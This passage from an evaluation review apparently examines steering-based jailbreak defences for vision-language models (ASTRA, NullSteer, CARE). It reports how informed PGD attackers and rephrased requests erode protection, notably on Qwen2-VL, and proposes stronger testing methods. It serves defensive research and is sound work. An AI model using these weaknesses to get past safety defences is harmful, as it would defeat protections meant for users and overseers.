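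So far, the attacker has prepared for a model without steering. Wang and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the model, the steering vector, the reference point and the steering strength. The attacker used PGD to compute 30 noisy pictures against the defended model. The table averages the ASR in the jailbreak setting over four noise limits:

| Model | No defence | ASTRA, ordinary noise | ASTRA, informed attacker |
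|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.6% | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.3% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.5% | 11.2% | 61.6% |

Wang and colleagues' description of the protection as robust in most cases is fair for MiniGPT-4, but LLaVA-1.5 loses half of the benefit and Qwen2-VL loses more than four-fifths. Testing with ordinary noise did not reveal this weakness in Qwen2-VL, which looked about as safe as the other two models.

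ASTRA holds up better in the toxicity setting on Qwen2-VL. The average score is 17.4 with an informed attacker, compared with 52.8 for the undefended model and 5.9 for ASTRA under ordinary noise. But the attack may have been too weak. The score is 24.56 at a limit of 16/255 and only 9.27 at 64/255, even though the larger limit permits every image that the smaller one does. The search at 64/255 must therefore have missed more effective images, so 9.27 underestimates what an informed attacker could achieve.

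Zhu and colleagues report this test of NullSteer only on MiniGPT-4. At 64/255, NullSteer lowers the ASR from 49.1% to 19.3%, compared with 13.58% under ordinary noise. ASTRA's ASR in the same test was 24.55%. NullSteer keeps most of its benefit and may do somewhat better than ASTRA, though 110 prompts are too few to be sure. MiniGPT-4 is also the model on which ASTRA lost the least effectiveness, so without a test on Qwen2-VL, Zhu and colleagues have little basis for claiming that NullSteer is stable against such attackers.

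Two later papers add to these doubts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (September 2026) found in *STEERPROBE* that rephrasing requests raised the average harmful-answer rate from 7.43% to 18.36%. The average covers three steering defences, including NullSteer and CMRM, and three models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Mitra (2026), writing about text-only models, argues in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that defences using a region of benign activations as their reference miss harmful inputs whose activations lie inside it. Coding errors have since left the paper's experimental results unsupported, but the argument is theoretical and does not depend on the experiments.

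### What a convincing test would contain

The most useful additional test would leave out one type of attack at a time. Fu and colleagues could learn CARE's malicious subspace without any pictures of written words, test it on those pictures, and then do the same for noise and text jailbreaks. Comparing each result with the full version of CARE would show how much the protection depends on learning from that type of attack. The harmful requests should stay the same throughout, because otherwise a change in the ASR could come from easier requests, as may have happened with LLaVA-1.5.

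The defence should also have one fixed setting, because whoever deploys it has to choose that setting before knowing which attacks it will face. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues chose ASTRA's strength separately for different attacks. For LLaVA-1.5 they used 10 for limited noise and 15 for unlimited noise, and for MiniGPT-4 they used 5 in the toxicity setting and 7 in the jailbreak setting. Their transfer test kept the strength fixed, so it is a better guide to real use than their main comparison.

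Research on adversarial images in other tasks offers examples of how to test a defence against attackers who know how it works. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence that randomly paraphrases and breaks down text to protect LLaVA-1.5 from images with adversarial noise. Its tests include attacks computed through the whole defence, which have to work on average across the random versions. They also include attackers without access to the model's weights, who compute noise on another model or learn from repeated queries.

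*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tests image classification with a wider range of attacks. Besides PGD and Auto-PGD, it uses one that searches for the nearest decision boundary and one that needs no gradients. The gradient-free attack is particularly useful because a defence can make gradients uninformative without removing the underlying weakness. If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than PGD, the PGD result overstated the defence's robustness. Testers can also check that the ASR doesn't fall as the noise limit rises, which requires no new experiments if they already have results for several limits.

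The same paper reports accuracy on clean pictures as well as under attack. Its methods score 64% to 67% on clean pictures, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier methods. Tests of a steering defence likewise need to report MM-Vet and over-refusal scores, measured at the exact setting used against the new attacks. Otherwise, a defence could seem to transfer well only because it steers so strongly that the model refuses or misreads everything.

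The test sets would also have to be larger. With 80 requests and an ASR near 35%, the standard error of one rate is about five percentage points. Distinguishing two defences whose ASRs differ by five points would take roughly 700 requests for each attack, or fewer if the testers compared the defences request by request.

Finally, the tests need larger models. The models in the experiments on ASTRA, NullSteer and CARE have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3-VL model has 8 billion. Transfer varies so much among Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 that results from these three can't predict how a much larger model would behave. A team could start by running the noise, written-word and informed-attacker tests on several sizes of one model family, to see whether protection changes with size when the design stays much the same.
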